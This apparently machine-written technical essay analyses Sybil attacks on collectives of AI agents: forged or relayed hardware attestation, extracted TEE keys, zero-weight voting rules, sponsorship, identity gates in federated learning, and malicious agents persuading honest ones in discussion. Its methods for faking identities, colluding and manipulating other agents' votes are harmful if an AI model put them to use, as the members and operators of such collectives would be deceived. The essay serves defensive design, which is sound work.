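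Both attacks worked on Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, which use older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, by the WireTap team, extended the attack to servers with DDR5 memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. An earlier study had estimated that equipment for such an attack would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

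Researchers extracted an Intel machine's key for certifying other attestation keys. The machine had "UpToDate" status, meaning that Intel considered it fully patched. With the key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report without running anything in a trusted execution environment (TEE). They used forged evidence against BuilderNet, a system for assembling blocks of Ethereum transactions, and showed that a dishonest operator could, without detection, read its secrets and profit from advance knowledge of other people's trades.

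On an AMD Zen 5 processor, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but they do not report extracting AMD's attestation key. Sakurai explains that Intel's attestation keys are in main memory at times, which exposes them to this kind of attack. An attacker who steals an agent's own signing key compromises one identity in a collective, whereas an attacker who steals the attestation key can create new ones.

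Intel and AMD treated the attacks as outside what their products promise. Intel assigned no vulnerability number to WireTap or Battering RAM and said that TEE.fail did not change its position. It suggested a memory-integrity feature on newer Xeons as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD announced no planned mitigation for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), or for Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

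Excluding physical attacks is defensible for a cloud customer, because the provider secures the building and the customer mainly worries about remote intruders and other tenants. In an open collective, the applicant owns the machine and has a reason to cheat, so the exclusion leaves out the most important case. Chuang and colleagues see the same gap in blockchain networks that let anyone with a valid attestation join from any location.

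Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires the attacker to compromise the operating system's kernel. This other obstacle is equally weak when the attacker owns the machine, because an owner already has full control of the operating system.

If the collective doesn't record which chip each identity uses, an operator with one suitable server can extract its key with less than $1,000 of equipment and create 21 identities, or 21,000, for as long as the key remains valid. Renting 21 enclave servers would cost roughly three times that every month. If the collective does record chips, ten identities still require ten processors. Extracting their keys would cost more than enrolling them honestly and would produce no extra votes, though it would let the operator lie about its software.

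### Attacks through software

In 2026, researchers published Fabricked, an attack on AMD's EPYC servers. Tom's Hardware reports that it let a malicious host forge attestation reports without physical access and succeeded every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* attributes the flaw to a missing check in the firmware of some Zen 5 products and lists firmware fixes. Attestation handles this kind of failure best, because the maker accepts responsibility and verifiers can require the repaired firmware.

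Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found a harder case in EPYC Milan, AMD's first server generation with SEV-SNP. AMD derives each attestation key from a secret root seed in the chip and the version of the firmware. In simplified form, the seed for version v is

S(v) = H(S(v + 1))

where H is a hash function and the chain starts from the root seed at the highest possible version. Firmware can compute the seeds of older versions but can't reverse the hash to get those of newer ones. An attacker who takes over old firmware therefore shouldn't be able to sign as new firmware.

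Shen and Qin used software to extract the root seed from a machine they fully controlled. An attacker with that seed can forge attestation reports for any firmware version, including those AMD has not yet released.

The attack has two stages. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that doesn't work on modern firmware. Shen and Qin reported the second stage on 8 April 2026. AMD replied three weeks later that no action was necessary, because the second stage depends on the first.

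This reply doesn't seem to answer the objection. The owner of a Milan server can install old firmware, extract the seed, which firmware updates don't change, and forge reports that show current firmware. A verifier can't tell which owners have done this, so the only complete remedy is to exclude all Milan processors, including those of honest members. Recording chip IDs would still limit each compromised chip to one identity.

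### Leaked keys in Android phones

Android phones can attest to keys held in their security hardware, and apps use this to check that they are running on a genuine, unmodified phone. Manufacturers originally installed the attestation keys at the factory. Google's rules called for at least 100,000 devices to share each key, so that apps could not use it to track one person.

Some of these keys leaked, and people with modified phones used copies to pass the checks. Anyone with a leaked key can make any number of devices appear to belong to the original batch. Google publishes a list of revoked keys, but revoking a batch key also affects honest owners of phones in that batch. Waiting to revoke a key protects those owners but gives people with copies more time to use them.

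Google's replacement is remote key provisioning, which was optional in Android 12 and required for phones launched with Android 13. The factory records each device's public key, and the private key stays inside the device. Google's server later uses the public key to identify the device over the internet and issues short-lived certificates for new attestation keys that the device generates. A key leaked from one phone no longer compromises a whole batch, and factories no longer hold shared private keys that could be stolen.

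The new arrangement still doesn't let an outside collective count phones. Each app gets different attestation keys, and the phone replaces them regularly, which protects privacy but leaves no stable identifier. Google could tell that two requests came from the same phone, but a collective would need Google to impose a per-phone limit or supply a fixed pseudonym.

### Relay attacks

An operator may not need to steal a key if it can get attestation evidence from a genuine machine. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a relay attack in which malicious software forwards the verifier's request to another machine that has the approved environment, then presents that machine's evidence as its own. The verifier's nonce doesn't prevent this, because the genuine machine signs the current one.

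Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation check for graphics processors by presenting evidence from a different computer as their own, while their workload ran without protection. They did not have to extract an Nvidia key. They combined the relayed Nvidia evidence with a forged Intel attestation, so the verifier had two valid signatures but no reliable evidence that both came from the same machine.

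In a collective, one genuine server could answer challenges for ten others. An index of chips would expose this, but not an operator who borrowed or broke into ten different machines and relayed a challenge to each. This is equivalent to renting ten devices, except that the operator might pay nothing.

Other defences tie the evidence to a particular connection. An attestation that includes the approved program's public key is useless to anyone who relays it, because they don't have the private key. Sakurai points out that some systems bind only a nonce to the connection, which is weaker than binding the server's certificate.

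*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) distinguishes two ways an attacker can substitute the wrong endpoint. The attacker can use a live protected environment that the client's rules accept, or copy an attested machine's secrets to another machine. If the key is bound to the connection, the second method works only if the attacker can extract those secrets, which the TEE is supposed to prevent. The first method still works if the approved software lets its owner control what it signs.

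Measuring the response time is a poor alternative. Sakurai cites measurements in which a physical TPM took about 550 milliseconds to return a quote. A relay within one continent might add only a few tens of milliseconds, which a verifier could easily mistake for normal variation.

### Revocation when the owner is the thief

Certificate systems usually depend on the victim to report a stolen key, but an operator that extracts a key from its own server has no reason to report it. The collective may learn of the theft only when the operator sells the key, a researcher finds a copy, or two identities appear with the same chip ID.

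Sakurai notes that after a compromise is discovered, somebody must report it to the TEE's maker, which may take time to revoke the key. Suppose discovery takes 90 days, the maker takes another ten, and verifiers download the revocation list once a week. The operator can then use its identities for up to 107 days, long enough for 15 weekly ballots. Checking the list added no more than a millisecond in Sakurai's tests.

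The operator's identities vote with their own keys, which may remain on the membership list after the attestation key is revoked. The collective can find and remove these keys if it recorded which device was used for each admission, but it must also decide what to do about votes the operator has already influenced.

A collective can shorten part of the delay by keeping its own revocation list. It could suspend a suspicious chip while waiting for the maker to respond, at the risk of suspending an honest member. This works well for individual chip IDs. With a shared key, the collective must either accept unlimited forgeries or expel every honest member whose device uses that key.

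### Firmware versions and short-lived certificates

A verifier can also require every device to install a fix and attest again. *SGX.fail* describes SGX as unusual among TEEs in having procedures for recovering from a compromise. AMD has since provided something similar for some flaws. For a vulnerability in how processors load microcode (low-level instructions that control the processor), AMD says a protected virtual machine can use its attestation report to confirm that the fix is active.

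A version check works against a flaw only after somebody has discovered it and the maker has released a fix. The TEE.fail attack passed Intel's version check because there was no newer version to require. Members also need time to install updates, so a verifier that sets a short deadline will exclude some honest agents.

A version number may also fail to show whether a machine has been repaired. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers another physical attack, which AMD decided to fix although it considered the attack out of scope. The Milan update did not change the bootloader's reported security version, and AMD indicates the repair in a separate bit of platform information. A verifier that compared only bootloader versions would treat repaired and unrepaired machines alike. AMD released the update on 2 December 2025 but did not publish the bulletin until 11 August 2026.

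Short-lived certificates limit how long a copied key is useful, even if nobody notices the theft. If certificates last 30 days, an outsider who copies an attestation key can use it for at most 30 days, provided that renewal requires another secret that only the chip holds. An owner attacking their own machine can avoid this limit by using the real chip to renew the certificate and then extracting the next key. If they have the root seed, they may not need the chip.

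Expiry therefore helps most against stolen copies and leaked factory keys. Shorter lifetimes require honest agents to contact the issuer more often, and an outage there could stop all of them from voting.

### Machines in known hands

Since physical attacks require access to the machine, a verifier can check who has custody of it. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs the chip IDs of the servers it guards. A verifier checks the ordinary attestation, then looks for a matching signature from an organisation it trusts. This takes about five milliseconds. It also defeats some relay attacks, because evidence from an attacker's machine has the wrong chip ID. The organisation can withdraw its signature without waiting for the chip maker to act.

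Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry of chips and their locations. Additions require a majority vote and measures such as physical inspection by members. These requirements make registration expensive but reduce reliance on any one owner's claims.

These schemes suit a bank that wants its data to stay on guarded machines, but in an open collective they change who may join. An organisation's signature is useless if an attacker can set up its own organisation, so members have to approve a list of custodians. Newcomers with servers at home would then have to rent from an approved provider. The operator could also rent ten machines, but it would at least have to pay for all ten.

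### Limits on how often one device can win

Some systems try to detect a compromised device by examining its results. Proof of Elapsed Time, a method Intel designed for blockchains, uses TEEs to run a lottery. Each participant's enclave draws a random waiting time, and the participant with the shortest wait adds the next block. Anyone who can forge an enclave's statements can claim a very short wait every time.

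Intel's implementation therefore tests whether a participant has won too often. If each of n participants has the same chance p = 1/n of winning, a typical limit for the number of wins w after R rounds is

w ≤ Rp + z√(Rp(1 − p))

where z is the number of standard deviations that the system tolerates. With 20 participants, 100 rounds and z = 3, an honest participant expects five wins and the limit allows 11. A cheat can more than double its share without crossing it. After 10,000 rounds, the expected number is 500 and the limit allows 565, only 13% more. The test gets stricter as evidence accumulates, so it is weakest just after a compromise.

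Chen, Xu and colleagues (2017) found in *On Security Analysis of Proof-of-Elapsed-Time (PoET)* that breaking the processors of a share of participants on the order of log log n / log n is enough to endanger the system. This share shrinks as the number of participants, n, grows.

In REM, a blockchain design by Zhang, Eyal and colleagues (2017), processors earn chances to win a lottery by doing useful computation. REM sets a statistical limit on how fast a processor can plausibly win and rejects blocks from any that exceed it. The limit must be loose enough to accept honest members who are lucky or have fast processors, so an attacker can cheat up to that limit without having blocks rejected.

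A collective could use such a test if it chose moderators or proposers by lottery. The test would do little for an ordinary ballot, where ten forged members would each cast one vote, just as real members do. Even in a lottery, it works only if each win can be traced to a particular device. If one stolen key can represent any number of invented devices, each device can win at a normal rate while their operator collects most of the wins.

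## Giving unverified participants zero weight

A collective that verifies chips, companies or people will always have some unverified applicants. Under a zero-weight default, they may join and post, but each identity has no weight in the collective result until it passes verification.

### The weight formula

Let xᵢ be what member i submits, such as a rating out of 5, or 1 for a vote in favour and 0 for a vote against. Let wᵢ be the member's weight. The collective result is

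R = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

and the default sets wᵢ = 0 until member i passes verification. If an operator adds k unverified identities, each adds zero to the top sum and zero to the bottom one, so R stays the same whatever k is and however the identities vote.

A small positive weight does not have this property. Suppose the 20 honest members of the tool-list collective each have a weight of 1, and each unverified identity has a weight of w. The operator, with k unverified identities, outvotes a unanimous collective once kw exceeds 20. If w is 0.05, 400 identities produce a tie and 401 win.

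| Weight of an unverified identity | Identities needed against 20 unanimous members | Identities needed when members split 12 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 401 | 81 |
| 0.001 | 20,001 | 4,001 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Even at $0.0027 per identity, the median gas cost of a decisive rating on Base, 20,001 identities would cost only about $54.

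The collective could instead give all unverified identities together a fixed total weight, say 3. This limits the damage, but an operator with enough identities can take nearly all of that weight. Its almost three votes could then reverse a close vote, such as an 11 to 9 split among 20 members.

The same rule works for Byzantine agreement if the protocol counts only verified members in n and f. An unverified identity can then stay silent or send different members conflicting messages without affecting any quorum.

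If no member is verified, both sums are zero and the formula is undefined. This is true of a new collective until its founders verify each other, and it could happen to an established one if the verifier stayed offline until everyone's proofs expired. Counting everyone equally in this situation would be a mistake, because an attacker could cause it. It is safer to keep the last valid result and wait.

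The result is also fragile when only a few members are verified. If there is just one, that member decides everything alone. A collective can refuse to act unless the verified weight reaches a minimum, such as 14 out of 20, but then an attacker who can take seven members offline can block every decision.

Verified weight needs a cap per device, because one TPM can hold keys for many identities. With a cap of 1, ten identities on one chip get 0.1 each, and an operator with d devices has a total weight of at most d. The cap has to cover bonuses as well, because if long-standing members could earn a weight of 3, an operator with seven old devices would outvote 20 ordinary members.

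### Why newcomers pay for free names

Zero weight treats every newcomer as a possible cheat under a new name, which is unfair to most of them. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much of this unfairness a group can avoid. In their model, many players meet repeatedly in random pairs. Players stay for a limited time, occasionally make mistakes, and can change their names. They can still cooperate a good deal if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with good reputations.

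The game from Loiseau's lectures shows why this works. Two cooperating partners get 1 point each, while a lone cheat gets 2 and its victim loses 1. Suppose a member cheats and returns under a new name. If the group trusts newcomers, the new name immediately earns as much as the old one did, so the member gains by cheating in every round. If newcomers owe dues, the returning cheat must cooperate in its first round while an established partner cheats it, so it loses 1 point instead of gaining 1. Cheating then gains one extra point today but loses two in the next round, so it isn't worthwhile as long as a point in the next round is worth at least half a point today.

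Honest newcomers face the same dues, and the group loses too, because a pair in which one partner cheats gets 1 point in total instead of 2. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by leaving) can sustain significantly more cooperation than the one with dues. Their condition that players sometimes make mistakes is probably important. Without mistakes, a group could trust newcomers and threaten to stop trusting all of them the first time anyone cheated, and the threat alone might keep everybody honest. But occasional mistakes would eventually force the group to carry out the threat.

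Verification can let the collective trust a participant much sooner, because the participant's name then requires a chip that the collective will recognise again.

Agents that cannot verify their identity can still create new ones freely, so the penalty placed on newcomers still applies to them. Zero weight is a particularly harsh form of that penalty because good behaviour alone never lifts it, and an agent without an acceptable chip could be helpful for years and still have no influence.

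### Honest members without suitable hardware

Suppose 12 of the 20 honest members run on rented virtual machines that the collective does not accept, and oppose a new tool. The other eight have physical TPMs and support it. The collective would reject the tool 12 to 8 if all votes counted equally, but it adds the tool 8 to 0 if unverified members have zero weight, even though no attacker has taken part. This split is plausible because a tool that works well on a physical server may work badly on a virtual one.

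As with Byzantine agreement, the exclusion also makes attacks cheaper. An operator now needs nine devices instead of 21 to outvote the verified members, so at $20 per device the cost falls from $420 to $180. A stricter standard of proof can make a collective less secure if it removes honest members faster than it raises the price of a fake member.

Other honest agents may lose their votes because the verifier doesn't recognise their chip's maker, or because they move between machines and struggle to produce fresh proofs on time.

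The collective can at least monitor how zero weighting affects its decisions by calculating each result twice, once with verified weights and once with equal weights, and acting only on the first. Either Sybil identities or excluded honest members could cause a gap between the two results on a single ballot. If the gap persists over many ballots that nobody had much reason to attack, the collective should look harder for ways to let honest unverified members in.

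### Sponsorship, probation and checkable work

The most direct way for a newcomer to gain weight is sponsorship, in which a verified member who knows the newcomer vouches for it. However, if sponsors can give full votes to any number of newcomers, sponsorship creates unlimited weight, as does the vouching that Douceur analysed.

Sponsors could share their own weight with newcomers. For example, a member that sponsors one newcomer might keep half a vote and give away the other half. The total stays at 1 per device, so an operator gains nothing by sponsoring its own newcomers, but honest members may be reluctant to give up half a vote. The collective could instead let each verified member sponsor one newcomer at full weight. Attackers will use every sponsorship, however, and honest members may not. If no honest member sponsored anyone, an attacker with 11 devices could cast 22 votes against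 the honest members' 20.

Probation gives newcomers a small weight that grows over time. In *Internet 3.0*, Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025) propose a ranking system for AI agents in which a new identifier starts with limited influence. This influence increases over several reporting periods, or sooner if the agent puts down a stake or provides an attestation. Probation suits a market where agents have to do paid work for real customers. In a ballot, a waiting period alone is a weak test because an operator can put 401 identities through the same 30-day probation at once and end up with 401 full votes, which is worse than if each identity had kept a weight of 0.05.

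A newcomer could also earn weight by doing tasks whose results others can check. For example, it might reproduce a reported fault in one of the listed tools, and a verified member could repeat the steps. The operator has to do some work for every identity, but a language model can do many such tasks with little effort, and one server can do them one after another for different identities. Passing therefore shows that an applicant is competent but does not show that it has a separate operator.

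Checkable work is a better substitute for a vote. If an unverified agent posts a test showing that a tool leaks passwords, any verified member can run the test in an isolated environment and vote based on the result, regardless of who wrote the test or how many identities the author has. Honest agents without attested hardware can influence some decisions this way, but not decisions about taste or priorities, which can't be tested.

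### An identity gate in federated learning

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, measured what happens with and without a zero-weight rule. In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends back the changed parameters, and a central program called the aggregator averages them. The usual average is

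w = Σ nₖwₖ / Σ nₖ

where wₖ is hospital k's version of the model and nₖ is the number of records it says it used. This is the weight formula again, with each participant choosing its own weight.

The researchers divided 546,028 hospital admissions from one American database among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. From the tenth round of training, two to 15 Sybil identities joined and claimed to have as many records as an average hospital. The researchers scored the model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

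The gate accepted updates only from hospitals with a credential signed by a trusted issuer, such as a licensing board. Without the gate, two Sybil identities that sent random parameters reduced the AUC to 0.826, and five reduced it to 0.568. With the gate, the AUC was 0.873 for every number of Sybil identities up to 15, which was 60% of the participants. The AUC was 0.874 with no attack.

Tertulino and colleagues point out that this result follows from the design, because an update that the aggregator ignores can't change the average. The experiment does confirm that the software enforced the rule, as the registry rejected all 15,785 updates that Sybil identities tried to register during training.

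In one attack, the Sybil identities trained on real records with the outcomes reversed, so their updates resembled those of ordinary hospitals.

| Defence | AUC with 5 Sybil identities | AUC with 10 Sybil identities |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median of each parameter | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity gate with plain average | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The median worked well while honest hospitals were the majority and failed when Sybil identities reached half of the participants. An AUC of 0.186 is far worse than guessing, because the model had learned to rate survivors as more likely to die than the patients who died.

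FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble each other. It did well in this attack because the Sybil identities were all learning the same false pattern, which made their updates similar. But when five Sybil identities sent random parameters and each added its own noise, their updates were less alike than those of the honest hospitals. FoolsGold then shifted weight away from the hospitals until the Sybil identities had all of it, and the AUC fell to 0.464. A collective of language models that penalised agents for similar answers could make the same mistake, since honest agents often agree because they are right.

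The gate did not stop members with valid credentials. When the largest hospital reversed its own outcomes, the average AUC over three runs was 0.746, and in one run the model scored 0.480. When the two largest reversed theirs, the average was 0.411. Combining the gate with the median solved this problem, raising the scores to 0.894 and 0.893, because one or two bad hospitals out of ten are a minority. Tertulino and colleagues recommend this combination. A collective that rates tools could likewise take the median of its verified members' ratings.

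Hospitals suit an identity gate unusually well because public authorities already license them. The scheme's security depends on an honest issuer, and a fake identity is as hard to get as that issuer is to deceive or corrupt. The same reasoning would apply to an open collective that replaced the licensing board with a hardware check, but fake identities would be much easier to get.

Tertulino and colleagues also question whether such a gate needs a blockchain. Registering ten hospitals' updates would cost about $28 per round on Ethereum, or about $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it. If all the hospitals trust one operator, ordinary certificates would exclude Sybil identities just as well at almost no cost. The blockchain's advantage is that every member can check whom the registry admitted.

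### Trust that has to come from a member

Ethereum's ERC-8107 is a proposed standard for admitting agents through endorsements. It identifies agents by names such as alice.eth and assigns one of four trust levels to each relationship between two names. "Unknown" is the default and "cannot contribute to validation". "None" means an agent has withdrawn an endorsement, while "Marginal" and "Full" express partial and complete trust.

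Whoever organises a task chooses a gatekeeper and sets the conditions for admission. A candidate gets in if a chain of endorsements connects the gatekeeper to them, every endorsement in the chain meets the required level, and the gatekeeper has not denied anyone on it. An attacker can create a thousand names that fully trust each other, but none of them gets in unless a qualifying chain reaches it from the gatekeeper.

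One mistaken endorsement can let in many names controlled by the same operator. Suppose the gatekeeper trusts A, and A wrongly endorses the operator's agent M. If chains may have three links, M can endorse any number of the operator's other names, and all of them get in. With a limit of two links, M gets in but can't bring anyone else. An organiser can also require every chain to pass through an established member, called an anchor. These settings limit the damage, but a low link limit also excludes honest newcomers who don't know anybody close to the gatekeeper.

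ERC-8107 does not check that two names have different operators. Several names can point to one blockchain address, and each can gain admission through its own endorsements. If the gatekeeper denies one name, the same address can still enter under another. A collective that gave every admitted name a vote would have to check for shared addresses, and operators could avoid that check by using a separate address for each name.

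Names can also be transferred, and the new owner inherits every endorsement the old one received. An operator could therefore meet the endorsement requirement by buying a name, without persuading anyone to endorse it. For important uses, the proposal recommends that endorsements expire within 90 days, which limits how long a buyer benefits but makes more work for honest members.

Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve applies the maximum-flow method behind Bazaar to payments between agents. A link's capacity is the amount of money one agent will risk on another, and a payment goes through only if the paths from buyer to seller have enough free capacity. The system reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Positive or neutral feedback frees it, and negative feedback uses it up permanently.

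If honest agents have two links with a capacity of 10 each to an attacker's agents, they can have at most 20 at risk, however many identities the attacker adds. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit.

AgentValve accepts some loss, whereas a strict zero-weight rule aims to give unverified identities no effect. Accepting some loss seems reasonable for payments, where a client can decide how much it can afford to lose. It would be less suitable for a vote, where a little influence can change the outcome.

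A newcomer that nobody trusts can buy its first link by paying a fee to one of the network's initial trusted agents. Attackers can buy links too, and each link raises the maximum possible loss, so the fee has much the same role as the price of a device. A patient attacker could presumably also earn more capacity by providing good service before cheating.

An attacker can also use AgentValve's feedback rule to harm honest sellers by buying from them and then complaining, which uses up capacity that honest buyers need. Zhang and colleagues limit the damage by capping the length of payment paths. With a cap of four links, an attacker who pays honest sellers $100 can destroy at most $300 of the capacity between honest agents.

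### Starting scores for newcomers

AgentRank-UC, the ranking method in *Internet 3.0*, avoids zero weights on purpose so that customers can find new agents. It calculates one score for how often other agents use an agent and another for how well the agent performs, then combines them. The usage scores x satisfy an equation of the same form as EigenTrust's:

x = αPᵀx + (1 − α)v

Here P contains the share of its calls that each agent sends to every other agent, in place of ratings. The prior v divides one unit of starting weight among all agents instead of a pre-trusted group, and α corresponds to EigenTrust's 1 − a. Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove that a group S of colluding agents can have a combined usage score of at most

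α + (1 − α)v_S

where v_S is the group's share of the prior. If α is 0.8 and the group's prior is almost zero, the bound is still about 80%.

The group would reach 80% only if all honest agents sent all their calls to it. If honest agents send it a share q of their calls and the group keeps all its own calls to itself, the equation gives

x_S = ((1 − α)v_S + αq) / (1 − α + αq)

With a prior near zero, the group gets about 4% of the usage score when it receives 1% of honest agents' calls, as in the EigenTrust example, and about 29% when it receives 10%. A group that starts with zero weight can therefore still gain score once honest agents begin to use it.

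The choice of prior matters even more, because if every identity gets an equal share, an operator that adds 980 identities to 20 honest agents has 98% of the prior. Under the formula, it then gets 98% of the usage score even if no honest agent calls it. Krishanamachari and Rajesh allow the prior to favour verified or attested agents, and an open collective would need to use that option. They require every agent to have a positive prior, so the collective would have to cap the total for unverified agents rather than set it to zero.

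The performance score is meant to expose agents that are popular only with each other. But for the combined score, Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove only that such a group's share stays below 100%, and they assume that collusion doesn't improve the group's performance score. This assumption looks weak because the callers themselves report how well each call went. The proposal does include random audits of 1% to 5% of the reporting relationships, with penalties for agents that lie.

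### Attested nodes that ignore part of what they hear

Zero weight can also apply to information. Pigaglio and colleagues designed RAPTEE to improve Brahms, the protocol in which nodes learn about each other by exchanging lists of names. A small share of the nodes run attested code on Intel's SGX. These trusted nodes discard part of the lists they request from untrusted nodes, but exchange lists freely among themselves. They recognise each other through a secret key they receive after attestation, and are otherwise designed to behave like ordinary nodes so that attackers can't single them out.

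In a network of 10,000 nodes, 10% of them malicious, attesting only 1% of the nodes reduced the share of malicious entries in honest nodes' membership lists by up to 17%. When 30% of the nodes were malicious, the reduction fell to 8%. These reductions are relative, so a 17% reduction would take a list from 40% malicious entries to about 33%.

Discarding everything from ordinary nodes worked fairly well when 10% of the nodes were malicious, but at 30% it reduced malicious entries by no more than 5%, because the trusted nodes took too long to find each other. Pigaglio and colleagues got better results in most cases by letting each trusted node discard between 20% and 80% of what ordinary nodes sent it, depending on how many other trusted nodes it had recently met. Members that know little about a network may have to use information from unverified participants, even if they would never give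 those participants a vote.

RAPTEE assumes that something else has already limited the number of Sybil identities, so its figures measure how well a few attested nodes cope with a fixed share of malicious ones. They don't cover an attacker who keeps adding identities. The large test also ran on ordinary processors, with delays added to imitate SGX. All trusted nodes share one key, so an attacker who extracted it from a single enclave could probably pass as any number of trusted nodes.

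### Members who can speak but not vote

The proof that unverified identities leave R unchanged treats each verified member's vote xᵢ as fixed. If members read unverified posts before voting, those posts can change xᵢ. In the discussion experiments by Huang and colleagues, three attackers persuaded a majority of the honest agents, so removing the attackers' votes would not have changed the winner. In the tool-list collective, an operator with no votes could turn a 12 to 8 rejection into an 11 to 9 approval by persuading three members.

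The collective could bar unverified agents from posting. This would close the most obvious channel for attacks, but it would also silence an honest agent whose test shows that a tool leaks passwords. An attacker could still publish misleading pages elsewhere on the internet for members to find.

A more moderate approach is to let unverified agents speak without counting them. They could post in a separate channel, where members could look for claims to check without considering how many accounts repeat a claim. As with senders' names in a debate, the software should show each sender's status outside the message text.

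Each verified member could also record a provisional vote before reading any unverified posts, then vote again after the discussion. If ten members changed their minds, and the only new material was confident messages from unverified accounts, the collective could delay the decision and look for independent evidence. Comparing the two votes would reveal a sudden shift, but it would not prevent persuasion. It could also cause needless delays when an unverified agent had pointed out a real mistake.

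Members also need to limit how much they read, because an attacker who can create identities freely can send any number of messages. Suppose each member reads ten messages per round from unverified senders picked at random. If five of those senders are honest newcomers and 995 are Sybil identities, a member will read a message from an honest newcomer only about once in 20 rounds. The limit protects members' time, but nearly all the unverified messages they read still come from the attacker.

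Systems based on trust links divide attention better. Zhang and colleagues cite Ostra, which uses credit to limit unwanted messages, and SumUp, which limits the influence of votes cast through a trust network. A collective could adapt this idea by letting each verified member forward ten messages a week from unverified agents. The 20 members could forward at most 200 a week, however many unverified identities existed. If readers marked a message as unwanted, the member who forwarded it would lose part of its allowance.

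An honest newcomer or an attacker would need to convince only one member that its message was worth reading. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a single persistent speaker produced most of the effect. An allowance should therefore also limit how often members forward messages making the same claim, though an attacker can reword a claim more easily than software can recognise the reworded version.

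## What attested identity does not show: common owners, shared evidence and hijacked agents

Suppose the tool-list collective now has 30 members, each with its own genuine device. Nobody has extracted a key, and unverified identities have zero weight. If all 30 vote to add a tool, the signatures show that 30 machines gave the same answer, but not that the agents made 30 separate judgements. One company could own ten of the machines, another ten agents could have read the same review, and someone could have sent the rest a message that persuaded them.

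### One owner with many devices

A company that owns ten of the 30 devices has enough votes to break Byzantine agreement, and it violates no rule if the collective counts only devices. The collective could cap the weight of each owner, as it does for each device, but it would need evidence of who owns which devices.

Hardware can't supply this evidence, because a chip's certificate contains no information about its operator. Even a certificate that named the buyer would not show who decides how the agent votes.

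A limit on identities per person would help more. *Personhood credentials* (2024) points out that somebody with one verified account can still post misleading content, but can't amplify it from other accounts that seem independent. The limit could be higher than one, such as three unlinked accounts per person on a site. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes a system in which an identity credential in a digital wallet gives each person at most k identities per site in each period. A program can use only the identities of the person behind it. If k were 3, an operator would need four people to get ten identities, however many machines it owned. The design excludes anyone without such a credential, and a state could cut people off by revoking theirs.

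### People who hand over control

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, shows how a limit per person can fail. It aimed to give each person one account, one vote and an equal share of rewards. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how it worked. Every one to three weeks, all participants solved six picture puzzles in the same two minutes, so one person could hardly keep up more than two or three accounts. This met Douceur's condition that all tests happen at once. Idena also discouraged people from selling accounts by locking up 20% of each account's rewards. A seller could withdraw that money after the sale, and the withdrawal destroyed the account.

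According to the study, bots did not get past the puzzles during this period. But some operators, whom the study calls puppeteers, took over accounts by getting real people to keep solving the puzzles and hand over their keys, sometimes for pay. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of all accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. If the 23 had acted together, they would have exceeded the one third of faulty members that Byzantine agreement can tolerate.

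Idena's own rewards covered the cost of buying control of accounts. Each account earned $2 to $14 per round, so a puppeteer with ten accounts collected $20 to $140 and made a profit by paying their owners less than that. A collective that doesn't pay its members would attract fewer puppeteers, unless its decisions were worth money to somebody. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

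Ohlhaver and colleagues distinguish showing that a separate human is behind each account from showing that those humans act for themselves. They conclude that the second can't be separated from preventing collusion. *Clear Human Web* treats Idena as a warning and concedes that its own design only discourages renting, since a person who rents out an identity can't use that one of their k identities on the site during the rental.

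Attestation can even make it easier to sell control of a key. With key encumbrance, a voter's private key sits in a trusted execution environment whose code lets a buyer use the key for agreed purposes. Attestation can assure the buyer that this code is running and that the voter can't back out. *Liquefaction* (2024), which describes an implementation of such a wallet, traces the idea to "Dark DAOs", confidential markets for bribing voters in organisations that vote on a blockchain.

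*DAO Decentralization* (2023) suggests a defence in which voters prove that they have seen, or could have seen, their whole private key. Such a voter could leak the key, and so break any deal that depends on restricting it. But a hardware-rooted key is supposed never to leave its chip, so an honest owner could not give this proof. A collective that keeps keys in hardware to prevent theft may therefore have to give up this defence against owners renting them out.

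Ownership checks can't stop ten separate owners from agreeing to vote together, as in a rating ring. The collective could look for members who always vote alike, but honest agents may also vote alike if they rely on the same information.

### Reports that add no evidence

Suppose ten honest agents with ten different owners each report that a tool is safe, and all ten got this from one security review. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, offers a precise way to describe what is wrong with counting them as ten pieces of evidence. Let Θ be the fact that the collective wants to know, here whether the tool is safe. Let R be the reports it already has and Z a new one. Bara calls Z an epistemic Sybil if

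I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z would reduce uncertainty about Θ, on average, for somebody who already knows R. If it is zero, reading Z should not change that person's belief about Θ, even if Z has an honest author, comes from a separate device and uses original wording.

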